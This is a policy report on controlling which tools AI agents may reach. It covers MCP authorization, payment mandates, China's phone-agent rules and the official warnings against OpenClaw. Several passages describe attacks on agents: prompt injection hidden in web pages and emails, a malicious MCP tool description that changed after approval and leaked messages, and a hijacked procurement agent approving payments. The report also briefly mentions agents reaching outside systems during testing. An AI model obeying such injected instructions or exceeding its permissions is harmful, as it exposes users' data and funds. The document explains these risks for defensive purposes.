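# State control over the tools and APIs that AI agents may use

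## How an AI agent reaches a tool and who can stop it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools. A tool is any function, app, website or outside system that the agent can use to get information or to act, such as a calendar, a search engine, a payment page or a command line on someone else's computer. An agent can use many tools through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. Others offer only a screen made for people, so the agent has to click and type.

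In late 2024, AI companies began selling agents that can operate a whole desktop or browser. The UN telecommunications agency ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which booked holidays, filled in forms and completed purchases. During 2025 and 2026, authorities in China, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia began to decide which tools such agents may reach, with whose permission, and who is responsible when an agent goes beyond what was permitted. Some of these decisions concern phones, others civil servants' computers, and others whether a shop can refuse a customer's software. They all depend on fairly simple engineering, which determines who can stop an agent.

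### The tool-call loop

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a calendar or spend money, so other software has to do that for it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent's software sends the model the user's goal and a description of each available tool: its name, what it does and what arguments it takes.
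2. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. This request is a tool call.
3. The software reads the request and runs the operation.
4. The software sends the result back to the model as a further part of the same conversation.
5. The model outputs another tool call or a final answer, and the cycle repeats until there are no more calls.

Between the second step and the third, a developer can add a check that blocks any tool call that breaks a rule. Because the check runs outside the model, it works the same way whatever the model outputs. An instruction in the prompt to spend no more than €700 is much weaker, because the model may not follow it.

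For most tools, the company or person operating the agent runs the third step. This includes desktop and browser control, where the operator's software performs the clicks. Anthropic runs a few tools on its own servers, including web search and code execution, and the loop can repeat several times there before the operator gets anything back. If an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware, no model provider takes part in the loop.

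The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents and tools a common format, which avoids the slow work of connecting every agent to every tool by hand. A client program in the agent requests a list of tools from an MCP server, then calls a tool by name. The US National Security Agency's guidance note *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) treats MCP as the de facto standard. The project's own blog put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

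The protocol leaves much to its implementers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, says there "should" always be a human who can deny a call, and in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation. The NSA also quotes the project's admission that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

### Booking a trip

Suppose a consultant in Brussels types one instruction into a travel app: book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel around next month's client meeting, for no more than €700. The app passes the instruction to a model that another company hosts. To use the model, the app needs a credential (a password, key or token that proves a right of access), which in this case is a secret key that belongs to the app company. The model provider can suspend that key, and the model can decline the task.

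The agent first needs the date of the meeting, which is in a work calendar behind an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how the app gets access. The app's first request has no credential, so the server rejects it and specifies the permission required, in this case to read events. The app opens a browser window, where the consultant signs in and approves. An authorization server then issues an access token, which the app attaches to every later request. The token works only at that calendar server and only for the approved purposes, or "scopes". If the agent tries to add an event with a read-only token, the server returns an error.

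So three parties can refuse at this step: the consultant, whoever runs the authorization server (probably the employer), and whoever runs the calendar server. The authorization server issues access tokens, and the calendar server checks them. In practice there may be no such check, because authorization is optional in MCP, and the NSA found that many implementations omit authentication entirely.

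For flights, the agent queries an airline's API with a key that the app company holds under a contract with the airline. The airline may not learn the consultant's name until it has to issue a ticket. The airline can revoke the key, limit the number of queries, or allow searches but refuse bookings. The app company can also stop the call, for instance with an outgoing proxy, a program that lets traffic out only to approved addresses.

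The hotel has no API, only a website. The agent receives an image of the screen, the model outputs a click or some text, and the app performs it. The operating system has to let the app see the screen and act on it, and the system's maker can withhold that permission. The agent also needs the consultant's own login at the hotel site. The hotel can close the account or block the visit if it notices that software is doing the clicking.

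A service may well not notice that an agent is using its app through the screen. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, describes a phone with a built-in agent that ByteDance and ZTE released in December 2025. The agent could tap and click as if it were the user, and banks could not tell the two apart. Several of China's largest apps blocked the phone within days, before the country had rules for such devices. Gaode Map, a large mapping service in the same market, has connected to MCP, but the ticket seller Meituan has not, so an agent has to use the screen to buy Meituan's tickets.

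The last step is payment. The agent could type the consultant's saved card number into the hotel's form. The bank would then see an ordinary purchase and could decline it only for the usual reasons. A newer method is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced in September 2025. Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, where Mastercard has contributed a companion framework for proving what a user approved.

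AP2 replaces the click on "buy" with mandates, which are signed digital records of what the user has authorised. Before the agent starts, the consultant signs an open mandate that limits it to a hotel in Lisbon for two nights, a maximum price and a specific card. Once the agent chooses a room, a closed mandate ties the authorisation to that booking and amount. The hotel receives the purchase details, while the wallet that holds the card, the card network and the hotel's payment processor receive the payment details. Any of them can check the request against the limits and refuse it.

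Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, argues that this evidence matters because the user may be absent when the payment goes through. A record of what the consultant approved would help in a dispute, but it does not by itself settle who bears the loss from a wrong booking. AP2's list of parties who might bear it includes the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer.

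To carry out the consultant's one-sentence request, the agent has used a model key, a calendar token, an airline key, a screen permission, a hotel login and a payment mandate. Only the calendar token and the payment mandate give the other side a record it can check of what the consultant allowed the agent to do.

### Permission and its limits

Delegated authority is the limited permission that a person or organisation gives an agent to act for them. In the trip example, it consists of the token's scope and the mandate's limits. The consultant can delegate only their own rights, so a mandate to book a room does not settle whether the hotel has to deal with software at all. People and organisations also remain responsible for the permissions they grant, as Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* points out.

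Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The calendar token in the example follows this principle because it allows only reading. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes what can happen without it. In its scenario, a company tries to reduce friction by giving a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one minor tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to approve payments that an ordinary user could not. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent approved the payments. Security engineers call an agent misused in this way a "confused deputy". Narrow permissions do interrupt users more often, however, and people who see many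 requests for approval may stop reading them.

An allowlist permits only the tools or addresses on it and blocks everything else. A denylist blocks only what is on it, so it lets through anything nobody thought to include. The six agencies recommend listing approved versions of tools as well as their names, since a tool's owner can change it after approval. A broad entry can weaken an allowlist. For example, an agent allowed to use a general web browser can reach most of the web unless a second list restricts the addresses.

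Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to redirect what it does. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) lists emails, documents and web pages as places where such instructions can be hidden. The attack exploits the fourth step of the loop, when tool results enter the same conversation as the user's request. The model may then treat a sentence from a hotel page as if the consultant had typed it.

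Tool descriptions can also carry harmful instructions. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the agent to expose the user's messages. The description contained a harmless instruction at installation and changed to the harmful one after the second use, so whoever approved the tool had seen only the harmless version.

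Least privilege and allowlists reduce the damage from such attacks but do not eliminate it. For example, the hotel's page could hide an instruction to copy the consultant's calendar into the "special requests" box. The agent has permission to read the calendar and fill in the form, and the hotel is on the allowlist, so none of these checks would block the attack.

### The same model with different tools

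With the same model, the harm the consultant's agent can do depends on its access. If it can only read a calendar, the worst it can do by itself is report the wrong date. With a hotel login and a card, it can waste €700, or a lot more if nobody has set a limit. With an administrator's password to the employer's servers, it can delete the firm's files.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren argues that regulators should classify agents by how far they act unprompted and by the scope and sensitivity of the tools they can reach, because an agent that queries a search engine differs in kind from one with access to financial systems. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*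 concludes that network access matters too, citing incidents in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during testing.

Controlling tools therefore differs from controlling models. A rule about models applies to a small number of developers and covers every use of the model, harmless or not. A rule about tools can treat access to a calendar differently from access to a server password, but it has to cover a much larger group of app companies, employers, websites and device makers, and somebody has to apply it again at each new connection.

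A more capable model can do more with the same permissions, and the six agencies warn that agents may chain tools in sequences that nobody anticipated. A list of tools that was safe for one model may therefore need review after an upgrade. Tool rules also don't address harm that needs no tool, such as dangerous advice in plain text.

### Where a state can step in

A control point is a place between the model and the outside system where someone can allow, refuse or record a tool call. The trip passed through seven, counting the catalogue from which the app company picked its MCP servers. A state can apply several kinds of rule at these points. A ban forbids a tool or a use, and a licence allows it only with prior permission. Registration puts the agent or its operator on an official record. A consent rule requires a user or a service to agree before the agent acts, while compelled access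 obliges a company to open its system to agents it might prefer to keep out. Logging rules require records, and liability rules determine who pays. The last column of the table lists the rules that fit each point most naturally, though a legislature could try others.

| Control point | Who holds it in the trip | What they can do | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that hosts the model | Suspend the account, train the model to decline, withhold hosted tools | Ban, licence, logging, liability |
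| Agent operator | The travel app company | Choose the tools, check each call, ask the user to confirm | Ban on use in certain workplaces, registration, consent, logging, liability |
| Tool catalogue | Whoever runs the registry of MCP servers or the app store | Leave a tool out, remove it, approve only one version | Ban, licence, registration |
| Device or operating system | The maker of the phone or computer software | Grant or withhold the power to read the screen and tap | Ban, consent, compelled access |
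| Network | The employer's gateway or the internet provider | Block an address, filter and record traffic | Ban, logging |
| Receiving service | The calendar host, the airline, the hotel | Issue, narrow or revoke credentials, block visits | Consent, compelled access, logging, liability |
| Payment system | The wallet, the card network, the bank | Cap or decline a payment | Licence, consent, logging, liability |

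The information available for checking a tool call varies between these points. Since the July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol, the tool's name has appeared in the header of the web request, so a company's gateway can block calls to a named tool without reading the rest of the message. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) is a draft standard for finer checks. Under it, the gateway also examines the call's arguments before the tool runs, so it could allow a hotel booking at €300 but block one at €3,000.

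None of this helps when an agent uses the hotel's website through the screen, because the agent makes no MCP call to the hotel and its visit looks like any other on the network. The operator and the operating system are then in the best position to monitor the agent. The bank sees only part of the activity, and only when the payment arrives. A rule that works well for APIs may therefore have little effect if the agent can reach the same service through the screen.

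A state that wants to control an agent's tools therefore has to establish who decides whether the agent may use a tool and who, if anyone, can enforce that decision. These are often different parties. The hotel may forbid agents in its terms of use but be unable to detect one that uses a guest's login. The maker of the operating system could stop the agent with a single setting, but it has no obvious right to decide for the hotel or the guest, and if it sells a rival assistant, it has a motive to decide against their interests.

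## China's rules for agents built into phones

In December 2025, ZTE and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in as an agent. Owners could ask for a taxi or a takeaway, and the assistant opened the right app and tapped through the order. 闫 (Yan, 2026), in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车*, a report for the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, puts sales at tens of thousands of phones. WeChat and Alipay were among the apps that blocked the assistant. Eleven months later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a notice that favours the apps on this point, barring agents from forcing a call to an app unless the app's developer has agreed.

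### How the assistant operated other companies' apps

The Doubao assistant is a screen-operating agent, like the one that used the hotel's website in the trip example. On a phone, such an agent takes frequent screenshots and needs system permissions to simulate touches on the screen (母 [Mu], 2026, *150多款App拒绝“豆包手机”，智能体争夺超级应用，从抢流量转向谈合作*). App developers don't have to change anything, so the agent can try to operate almost any app on the phone. It can also see whatever the owner sees, including chats, identity documents and payment passwords.

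An ordinary Android app can get similar powers through the accessibility service, which exists for people who have difficulty seeing or touching a screen, but the owner has to turn that service on in the settings. A phone maker can give its own assistant the permissions when it builds the system, without the owner turning on the service. Experts told 环球时报 (Global Times) that unrestricted system-level access is a privacy and security risk, and that an agent working inside a sealed environment, such as a browser, is easier to contain.

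The alternative is an interface provided by the app's developer, for example through the Model Context Protocol. Mu points out that this makes permissions clearer, that each call leaves a trace, and that redesigning the app's screen doesn't break anything. But every developer has to build the interface and agree with every phone maker on what to open. StepFun, a Chinese AI company that began selling its own agent phone on 13 October 2026, chose this approach and largely gave up having the agent operate screens. It announced more than 100 connected apps at launch.

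ByteDance's assistant continued to operate apps through the screen, and the company tried to settle the question of permission with its own protocol. Its second phone with ZTE, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, received its network licence on 1 September 2026 and went on sale later that month from 5,999 yuan. ByteDance introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) with the phone, to let developers declare whether the assistant may operate their apps. For 30 days from 14 September, the assistant would operate other companies' apps only if their developers opted in. After that, it would operate any app whose developer hadn't refused, and developers could still refuse later. Yan reports that owners of the older phone complained because they could no longer use the assistant to order taxis and takeaways during the waiting period, while it still worked with ByteDance's own apps, such as Douyin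 and Feishu.

When the 30 days ended, the Doubao team published a list of more than 150 apps that had refused. Tencent accounted for 65 of them, including WeChat, QQ and the game *Honor of Kings*. The list also included Alibaba's Taobao, the payment app Alipay, Meituan, Pinduoduo, Didi and DeepSeek. People can still use all of these apps by hand on a Doubao phone.

### Security or control of traffic

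The companies that refused had security and commercial reasons, according to 央视新闻 (CCTV News) in *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026). Nobody has settled who is liable if malicious software takes over an agent that has the owner's permission, or if the agent leaks private data. The apps would also be handing customer relationships, data and the customer's point of entry to somebody else's AI.

The security argument rests on a real technical problem. An app's fraud system looks for taps that a person didn't make, because cheating software and scammers produce them as well as agents. A bank that lets every automated tap through therefore loses one of its defences. OhmyNews' *국가 표준 신원코드, 휴대폰 출고 단계부터 심는다*, a Korean commentary on the Chinese rules, adds that a remote-control fraudster needs the same permission to operate someone else's screen.

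宁 (Ning, 2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, reports, however, that two lawyers at a Fudan University seminar in the summer of 2026, Jiang Guoqiang and Mei Zhen, saw commercial interest as the practical reason for the blocks, with security and fraud prevention often serving as the public one. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest offer skips the advertisements and recommendations that an app sells. Mu heard something similar from the platforms. Many had no objection to agents as such, but objected to an arrangement in which customers start with the agent and the app earns a small fee for each call.

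StepFun's launch allows a rough test of the two explanations. Its phone uses agreed interfaces, which avoid most of the problems with reading screens, but Taobao, WeChat and Douyin were not among its first partners. If the big apps were worried only about screenshots and fake taps, one might have expected them to join. This is weak evidence, because such agreements take months to negotiate and the phone had only just come out. Alipay did join, and StepFun's agent passes the task to Alipay's own assistant, which recommends, orders and takes the payment. Alipay refused ByteDance's method and accepted one that kept the transaction under its own control, which fits both explanations.

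ByteDance has mixed interests too. It wants its assistant to enter other companies' apps, but it also owns Douyin, one of the apps that stayed out of StepFun's launch.

### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

While the companies argued, the government was working on a general policy. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. Much of the document promotes agents in 19 fields, from factories to courts. The State Council had already set a target of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The ministries also want agents that can carry out tasks across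 apps and devices, which is what the Doubao phone was built to do.

Several of its 38 numbered items concern tools. The sixth divides decisions into three classes: those only the user may take, those the agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take on its own. Users must keep the right to know about autonomous actions and the final say over them, and an agent must not exceed what the user authorised. The item doesn't specify which actions belong in which class. Geopolitechs lists placing orders, paying, deleting files and emailing customers as open cases. Chi Cheng, a lawyer at the Fudan seminar, suggested that agents could handle ticket bookings and searches, while the user would perform or separately confirm anything that disposes of assets or concerns legal identity.

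All three classes divide authority between the user and the agent, and none gives a role to the company whose app the agent operates. The May document leaves open whether an agent needs only the user's authorisation to order from Meituan or also needs Meituan's agreement.

In the ninth item, on the supply chain, the ministries want tighter security management of access to models, API calls and the extension tools that developers add to agents, along with a system for sharing warnings about faults in them. That would cover a case like the malicious WhatsApp server in the NSA's account, where a tool's description changed after somebody had approved it. In the fourth item, the ministries propose to "explore" platforms where agents would register. A registry could hold an agent's digital identity, its declared capabilities, the protocols it uses and developer information.

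Controls are stricter in more sensitive fields. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's regulator are to decide where agents may work, and may require filing, testing and product recalls. Recalls are unusual for software and could take away a product that users already rely on. For entertainment and ordinary office work, the ministries prefer self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The document names neither the sensitive sectors nor the tests, so a company can't yet tell from it what its duties are.

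The Opinions contain no commencement date and set no fines, although some secondary accounts describe them as enforceable from 15 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), on the central government's website, calls them guidelines, and Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, written by lawyers, calls them a policy document. The July date probably comes from a different instrument, the measures on AI services with human-like interaction, which the same three bodies issued with two other bodies. Those measures took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

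A company therefore can't break the Opinions as it can break a statute. The Opinions matter for what officials build on them. The industry ministry's notice six months later, for example, repeats their definition of an agent word for word.

### The notice of November 2026

The ministry published its *Notice on Strengthening the Network Access Management of Agent Terminal Devices* on 6 November 2026. The notice applies to phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices that come with an agent already installed, according to the Xinhua report *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周 [Zhou], 2026). It is the first to bring such devices, as a category, under a standard system of network-access regulation, according to *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (李 [Li], 2026).

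The notice has more force than the Opinions because it works through an existing licence. A phone needs a network access licence from the ministry before it can legally connect to China's public telecoms networks, so a maker can't sell a phone without one. IT之家 (IT Home), a technology news site, reproduced in full the notice's four tasks, which cover agents from development to distribution in app stores.

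The developer first checks that the agent works properly with each device. This "adaptation" covers how the agent uses permissions and communications, how it protects data and users' rights, and how it carries out tasks. The developer must list the compatible phone models and operating systems on the product's settings page. Before listing the agent in an app store, the developer must also give the store the results of these checks.

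The phone maker then takes the device through the licence test, which now includes the adaptation check. The maker must also have the phone assessed for fraud risks and have its anti-fraud functions tested in advance. Each agent should carry a unique identity code. After the ministry grants the licence, the phone on sale must match the one the laboratory tested. The maker must report any major change and submit the device for testing again.

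The third task covers upgrades to phones that people already own, because agents change far more often than phones do. Before a maker sends out a new version of the agent over the air, it must give the ministry a plan that sets out the timing, the number and type of users, the services and business model, and the measures for data security and fraud prevention. This release is in effect a trial. Afterwards the maker submits a report, and the ministry has experts assess the upgrade and gathers opinions before deciding whether the maker may formally offer the upgraded service.

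This gives the ministry an unusually direct say over an agent's tools. If a maker wants its assistant to start making payments, the plan would have to describe the new service. This causes delay, and the four tasks set no deadline for the ministry and make no exception for urgent security fixes. It is also unclear how far the tasks apply when the model runs on a server. A company could change what the assistant does by replacing that model overnight, without sending anything to the phone. The wording covers upgrades by "OTA and other means", which could include such a change, but nobody has had to apply it yet.

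The last task requires app stores to show users which devices an agent is compatible with and to refuse to install it on others. Stores must also inspect the agents they already offer, and correct or remove those that have not passed the adaptation check. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, will work with the testing laboratories to build a database that matches agent versions to phone models, according to *工信部为智能体终端立规* on 天极网 (Yesky).

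This last task also requires stores to have app developers declare, by electronic signature, whether they agree to let agents call their apps. An agent may not force a call to an app whose developer has not declared its agreement.

An official at the ministry told Xinhua that the notice gives equal weight to innovation and safety, and that greater trust in agents should help sell more phones. The notice covers only part of the market. It doesn't cover an agent that runs on a company's server and visits a shop's website, because such an agent needs no phone license or app store listing.

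### Identity codes, interface standards and the industry pledge

The identity codes come from a set of national documents on how agents connect. *各自为战vs统一协同*, from 天极网 (Yesky), describes the set's seven parts, which cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what an agent can do, discovery, interaction and tool calls. The codes have two levels, one for the agent as a product and one for each running copy, so that an investigator could trace an action to a particular copy. The part on tool calls sets a common format for exchanging lists of tools and making calls, which is roughly what the Model Context Protocol does elsewhere.

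These are guidance documents, a voluntary class of Chinese standard, and the November notice only directs makers to refer to them. But a maker that needs a licence will probably treat the reference as a requirement. The May Opinions, as translated by the newsletter Sinocism, call for faster work on basic standards for the interfaces between agents and software tools, application services and hardware. They also promote a Chinese Agent Interconnection Protocol and support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

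An identity code could resolve one of the banks' complaints, that they can't tell an authorised agent from a fraudster. But a tap on the screen doesn't transmit the code, so the bank's app would have to receive it from the operating system, or the agent would have to connect through an interface. The standards therefore make agreed interfaces more useful but do little for an agent that taps the screen, as the Doubao assistant does.

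Two days before the ministry published its notice, CAICT and companies including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Baidu and ByteDance's Douyin released a self-discipline pledge at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (联合早报, Lianhe Zaobao, 2026) reports that 20 organisations took part and that the pledge contains eight measures. The signatories promise to assess risks, monitor agents while they run, cut them off when they behave abnormally and leave users final control over important matters. *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》* (IT之家, IT Home) reports that CAICT presents the pledge as a way to carry out the May Opinions.

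The companies also promise to open interfaces and clarify authorisation and responsibility, so that different firms' agents can work together. Three weeks earlier, Tencent's apps had made up more than a third of the Doubao refusal list. The pledge doesn't oblige Tencent to open any particular app to any particular agent.

### Who can now refuse the Doubao assistant

ByteDance's protocol and the ministry's notice both ask developers to declare a position. They differ over the developer that never replies.

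| Developer's response | Under ByteDance's protocol | Under the ministry's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | The assistant may operate the app | An agent may call the app |
| Refuses | The assistant leaves the app alone | An agent may not force a call |
| Does not reply | The assistant may operate the app after 30 days | An agent may not force a call |

The last row matters most because China has millions of apps and most developers will never get round to making a declaration. ByteDance's own protocol would have let it open every app except the 150 or so on the list of refusals, whereas the notice would require a signature from each one it opens. CCTV News compared the protocol with the robots file, a short text in which a website declares which pages search engines may copy. Search engines treat a site without such a file as open, which is partly why they can search so much of the web.

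The four tasks don't define a forced call, so it is unclear how far the notice applies to the Doubao assistant. OhmyNews interprets the rule as the ministry's response to the Doubao dispute, which is the natural interpretation because the blocked phone was the best-known case of an agent entering apps without permission. ByteDance could argue for a narrower one. "Call" is the usual Chinese term for a request from one program to another, whereas the assistant taps buttons on the owner's instructions, and it is not obvious that the owner is forcing anything. Under that interpretation, the rule would cover requests through programming interfaces but not agents operating apps through the screen, the practice that started the dispute.

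If the broader reading holds, an agent needs the app developer's permission as well as the user's, and the developer can refuse without giving a reason or responding at all. A developer can also allow some agents and refuse others, because nothing in the four tasks requires it to treat them alike. Tencent has already made agreements that let agents from Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, OPPO and vivo enter WeChat by a route that Tencent controls. It could keep those agreements and continue to refuse ByteDance.

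Phone makers also benefit. Many run the app stores that will collect the declarations, and they have their own assistants to promote. A maker that wants signatures for its own agent also has to ask for them on behalf of other companies' agents.

ByteDance is in the weakest position because, as OhmyNews notes, it has a popular model but no messaging or payment service that other companies' agents have to use. It therefore has less to offer for access to WeChat than Tencent has to offer for access to a phone. However, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, helped draft the national standards.

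### Whether apps should have to agree

One argument for requiring app consent is accountability. When a developer has signed an agreement, both sides know in advance which agent may use the app, and they can agree on who pays if a booking goes wrong. If an agent taps through the screen without the developer's knowledge, a court would have to decide who pays. Developers can also make their consent conditional on safeguards, such as a separate confirmation before a transfer. Others besides the user have an interest too, since a WeChat chat contains messages from people who never agreed to let ByteDance's software read them.

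Users' consent may also be less informed than it looks, as advice from the Cyber Security Association of China suggests. In September 2026 the association urged companies to inform users again when an agent first runs, when its permissions change and before sensitive operations, and to stop using blanket authorisations and pre-ticked boxes.

*AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (冀 [Ji], 2026) makes the most detailed legal case against the rule. Chinese courts have sometimes required "double authorisation", meaning that a company taking a user's data from another platform needs permission from both the user and the platform. Ji argues that judges developed this test to settle particular disputes after the harm had occurred, under a general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, and never meant it as a condition of entry for a whole industry. Legislators revised that law in 2025 to prohibit companies from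 getting a rival's data by fraud, coercion or breaking technical protections, but did not require the rival's permission in advance.

In Ji's example, a user asks an agent to find a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou the next morning and book a window seat. Under double authorisation, the agent would break the rules by pressing buttons that the user could lawfully press. Ji would treat the agent's actions as the user's own, by analogy with the Civil Code's rules on agency, and cites an August 2026 US ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity as support. People who find apps hard to use, such as older patients booking a hospital appointment, would lose most from a refusal.

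The analogy is weak in one respect, since a person makes a few bookings a day and an agent can make thousands of requests. Ji accepts this and would let platforms act against automated activity that goes beyond what the user authorised. Ji would also treat agents that fake clicks on advertisements as fraudulent. Ji concedes that a company could use its users' permission to collect far more data than their tasks require, and that a single broad authorisation may not fit the task in dispute.

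The other objection, probably the more serious one, is that the rule harms competition. Tencent and Alibaba are developing their own agents, so requiring their consent lets them decide whether a rival's product works. A new company would have to negotiate with thousands of developers before its assistant was of much use, and those with the most important apps would have the least reason to agree.

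Most speakers at the Fudan seminar preferred a rule that depends on the task. The user's permission would be enough for everyday errands, while payments and other sensitive steps could need a further check. Liang Chenying, a lecturer in Shanghai, proposed that openness should be the principle and that a platform should need a legal basis for each restriction. The notice takes no account of the task, so a cinema-listings app and a bank have the same right to refuse. This makes it much simpler to apply than a task-based rule, because a store can verify a signature without anyone having to judge whether an errand is sensitive.

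An agent company blocked by an app could still turn to competition law. Zhai Wei of the East China University of Political Science and Law argues that a dominant platform that refuses outside agents without good reason risks breaking the Anti-Monopoly Law. Jiang cautions that dominance is hard to prove in China, and a case would come only after the refusal had caused harm. The four tasks also leave open whether a refusal that the notice permits could still be an abuse of dominance.

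The ministry may also intervene directly, as it did in 2021 when it told Tencent to stop blocking links to Alibaba's Taobao inside WeChat.

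## Which agents governments allow in their own offices

China's industry ministry had to use a licence to make phone makers respect app developers' wishes, but a government can often keep an agent off its own computers with an internal memo. It owns the machines, runs the network and employs the people who use both, and suppliers rarely have a right to have their software installed. In March 2026, Chinese authorities used this power against an agent called OpenClaw. The US Senate, Australia and the United Arab Emirates have dealt with the same worry in other ways.

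### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. A user installs it on a computer and sends it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's digital regulator, lists everyday uses such as compiling research from several websites, drafting emails and coordinating schedules. In China people call it "the lobster", after its mascot.

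OpenClaw needs far more access than a chatbot. According to Shanghai Jianqiao University's security notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, it can run system commands, open local files, read environment variables (settings where programs often keep passwords and keys), call outside services and install extensions. In practice, it can do most of what the user can do on the computer. Older versions also accepted connections from any network by default, and the university cites a monitoring count of more than 340,000 copies exposed to the public internet.

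If a clerk uses OpenClaw to sort an office inbox, a stranger's email could contain instructions that get the agent to send out a confidential file, an attack known as prompt injection. One researcher calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication a "lethal trifecta", according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. The agent can also go wrong without an attacker. One user reported that it sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage.

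Anyone can run a copy of OpenClaw, so a government can't ask a single supplier to switch it off. Instead, the government has to restrict its own computers, networks or staff.

### The notices of March 2026

In early March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. The Star, which carried the full Bloomberg report, says the ban also covered some employees' personal phones on the work network. One person said it extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use.

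The report relies on unnamed people describing a private announcement, so it is hard to tell how many offices received the strict version. It is also unclear whether the notices covered Chinese products built on OpenClaw, such as MaxClaw from the AI company MiniMax.

The public advice was milder. On 10 March the national cyber emergency centre warned about OpenClaw's weak default settings, as TechNode (2026) reported. A day later the industry ministry's database of software flaws published "six dos and six don'ts", according to Caixin's *MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). Under the full advice, offices should run OpenClaw on a separate part of the network, test it first, give it the minimum permissions, keep complete logs and not allow unapproved copies on internal networks. Where the agent can place financial trades, there should also be human review, a second confirmation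 for key operations and an emergency stop.

Some of this advice would make the agent much less useful. For example, users are advised not to visit websites of unknown origin or read untrusted documents. An office that applied this strictly could hardly let its agent open letters from the public.

A separate warning to industrial firms, carried by the news site Huanqiu, mentions more than 80 known flaws and advises against system-level permissions in principle. At its annual technology conference on 11 March, the central bank called for a "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly" approach to AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The remark concerned AI in general. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the emergency centre and an industry association issued further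 recommendations on 22 March for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers.

The main worry about OpenClaw was what it can access, but governments also exclude software because of who makes it. In July China warned users about alleged backdoors in Anthropic's coding agent, according to Hale's *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that in October the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, or developed by other firms using DeepSeek. A ban by supplier is easy to state, but it treats a chatbot with no access to files the same as an agent with an administrator's password.

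### Subsidies for the same software

While state offices were removing OpenClaw, local governments were offering money to companies that developed it further. Shenzhen's Longgang district asked for comments on a draft policy that would subsidize OpenClaw applications by up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000). Agencies in other cities, including Wuxi, made similar offers. Tencent and Alibaba had released their own versions, and MiniMax's shares had risen by nearly 640% in the two months since its listing.

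The two policies conflict less than they seem to. A district presumably wants start-ups and jobs, and it subsidizes companies that build on OpenClaw, not officials who want to use it at work. The notices protect state data. Beijing also wanted the industry to grow, as the Implementation Opinions confirmed in May.

But the subsidies make the notices harder to enforce, because they help produce easier-to-use versions of the software that the same employees can try at home. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies extraordinarily quickly, but that agent adoption was still outpacing them.

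### The US Senate's approved chat tools

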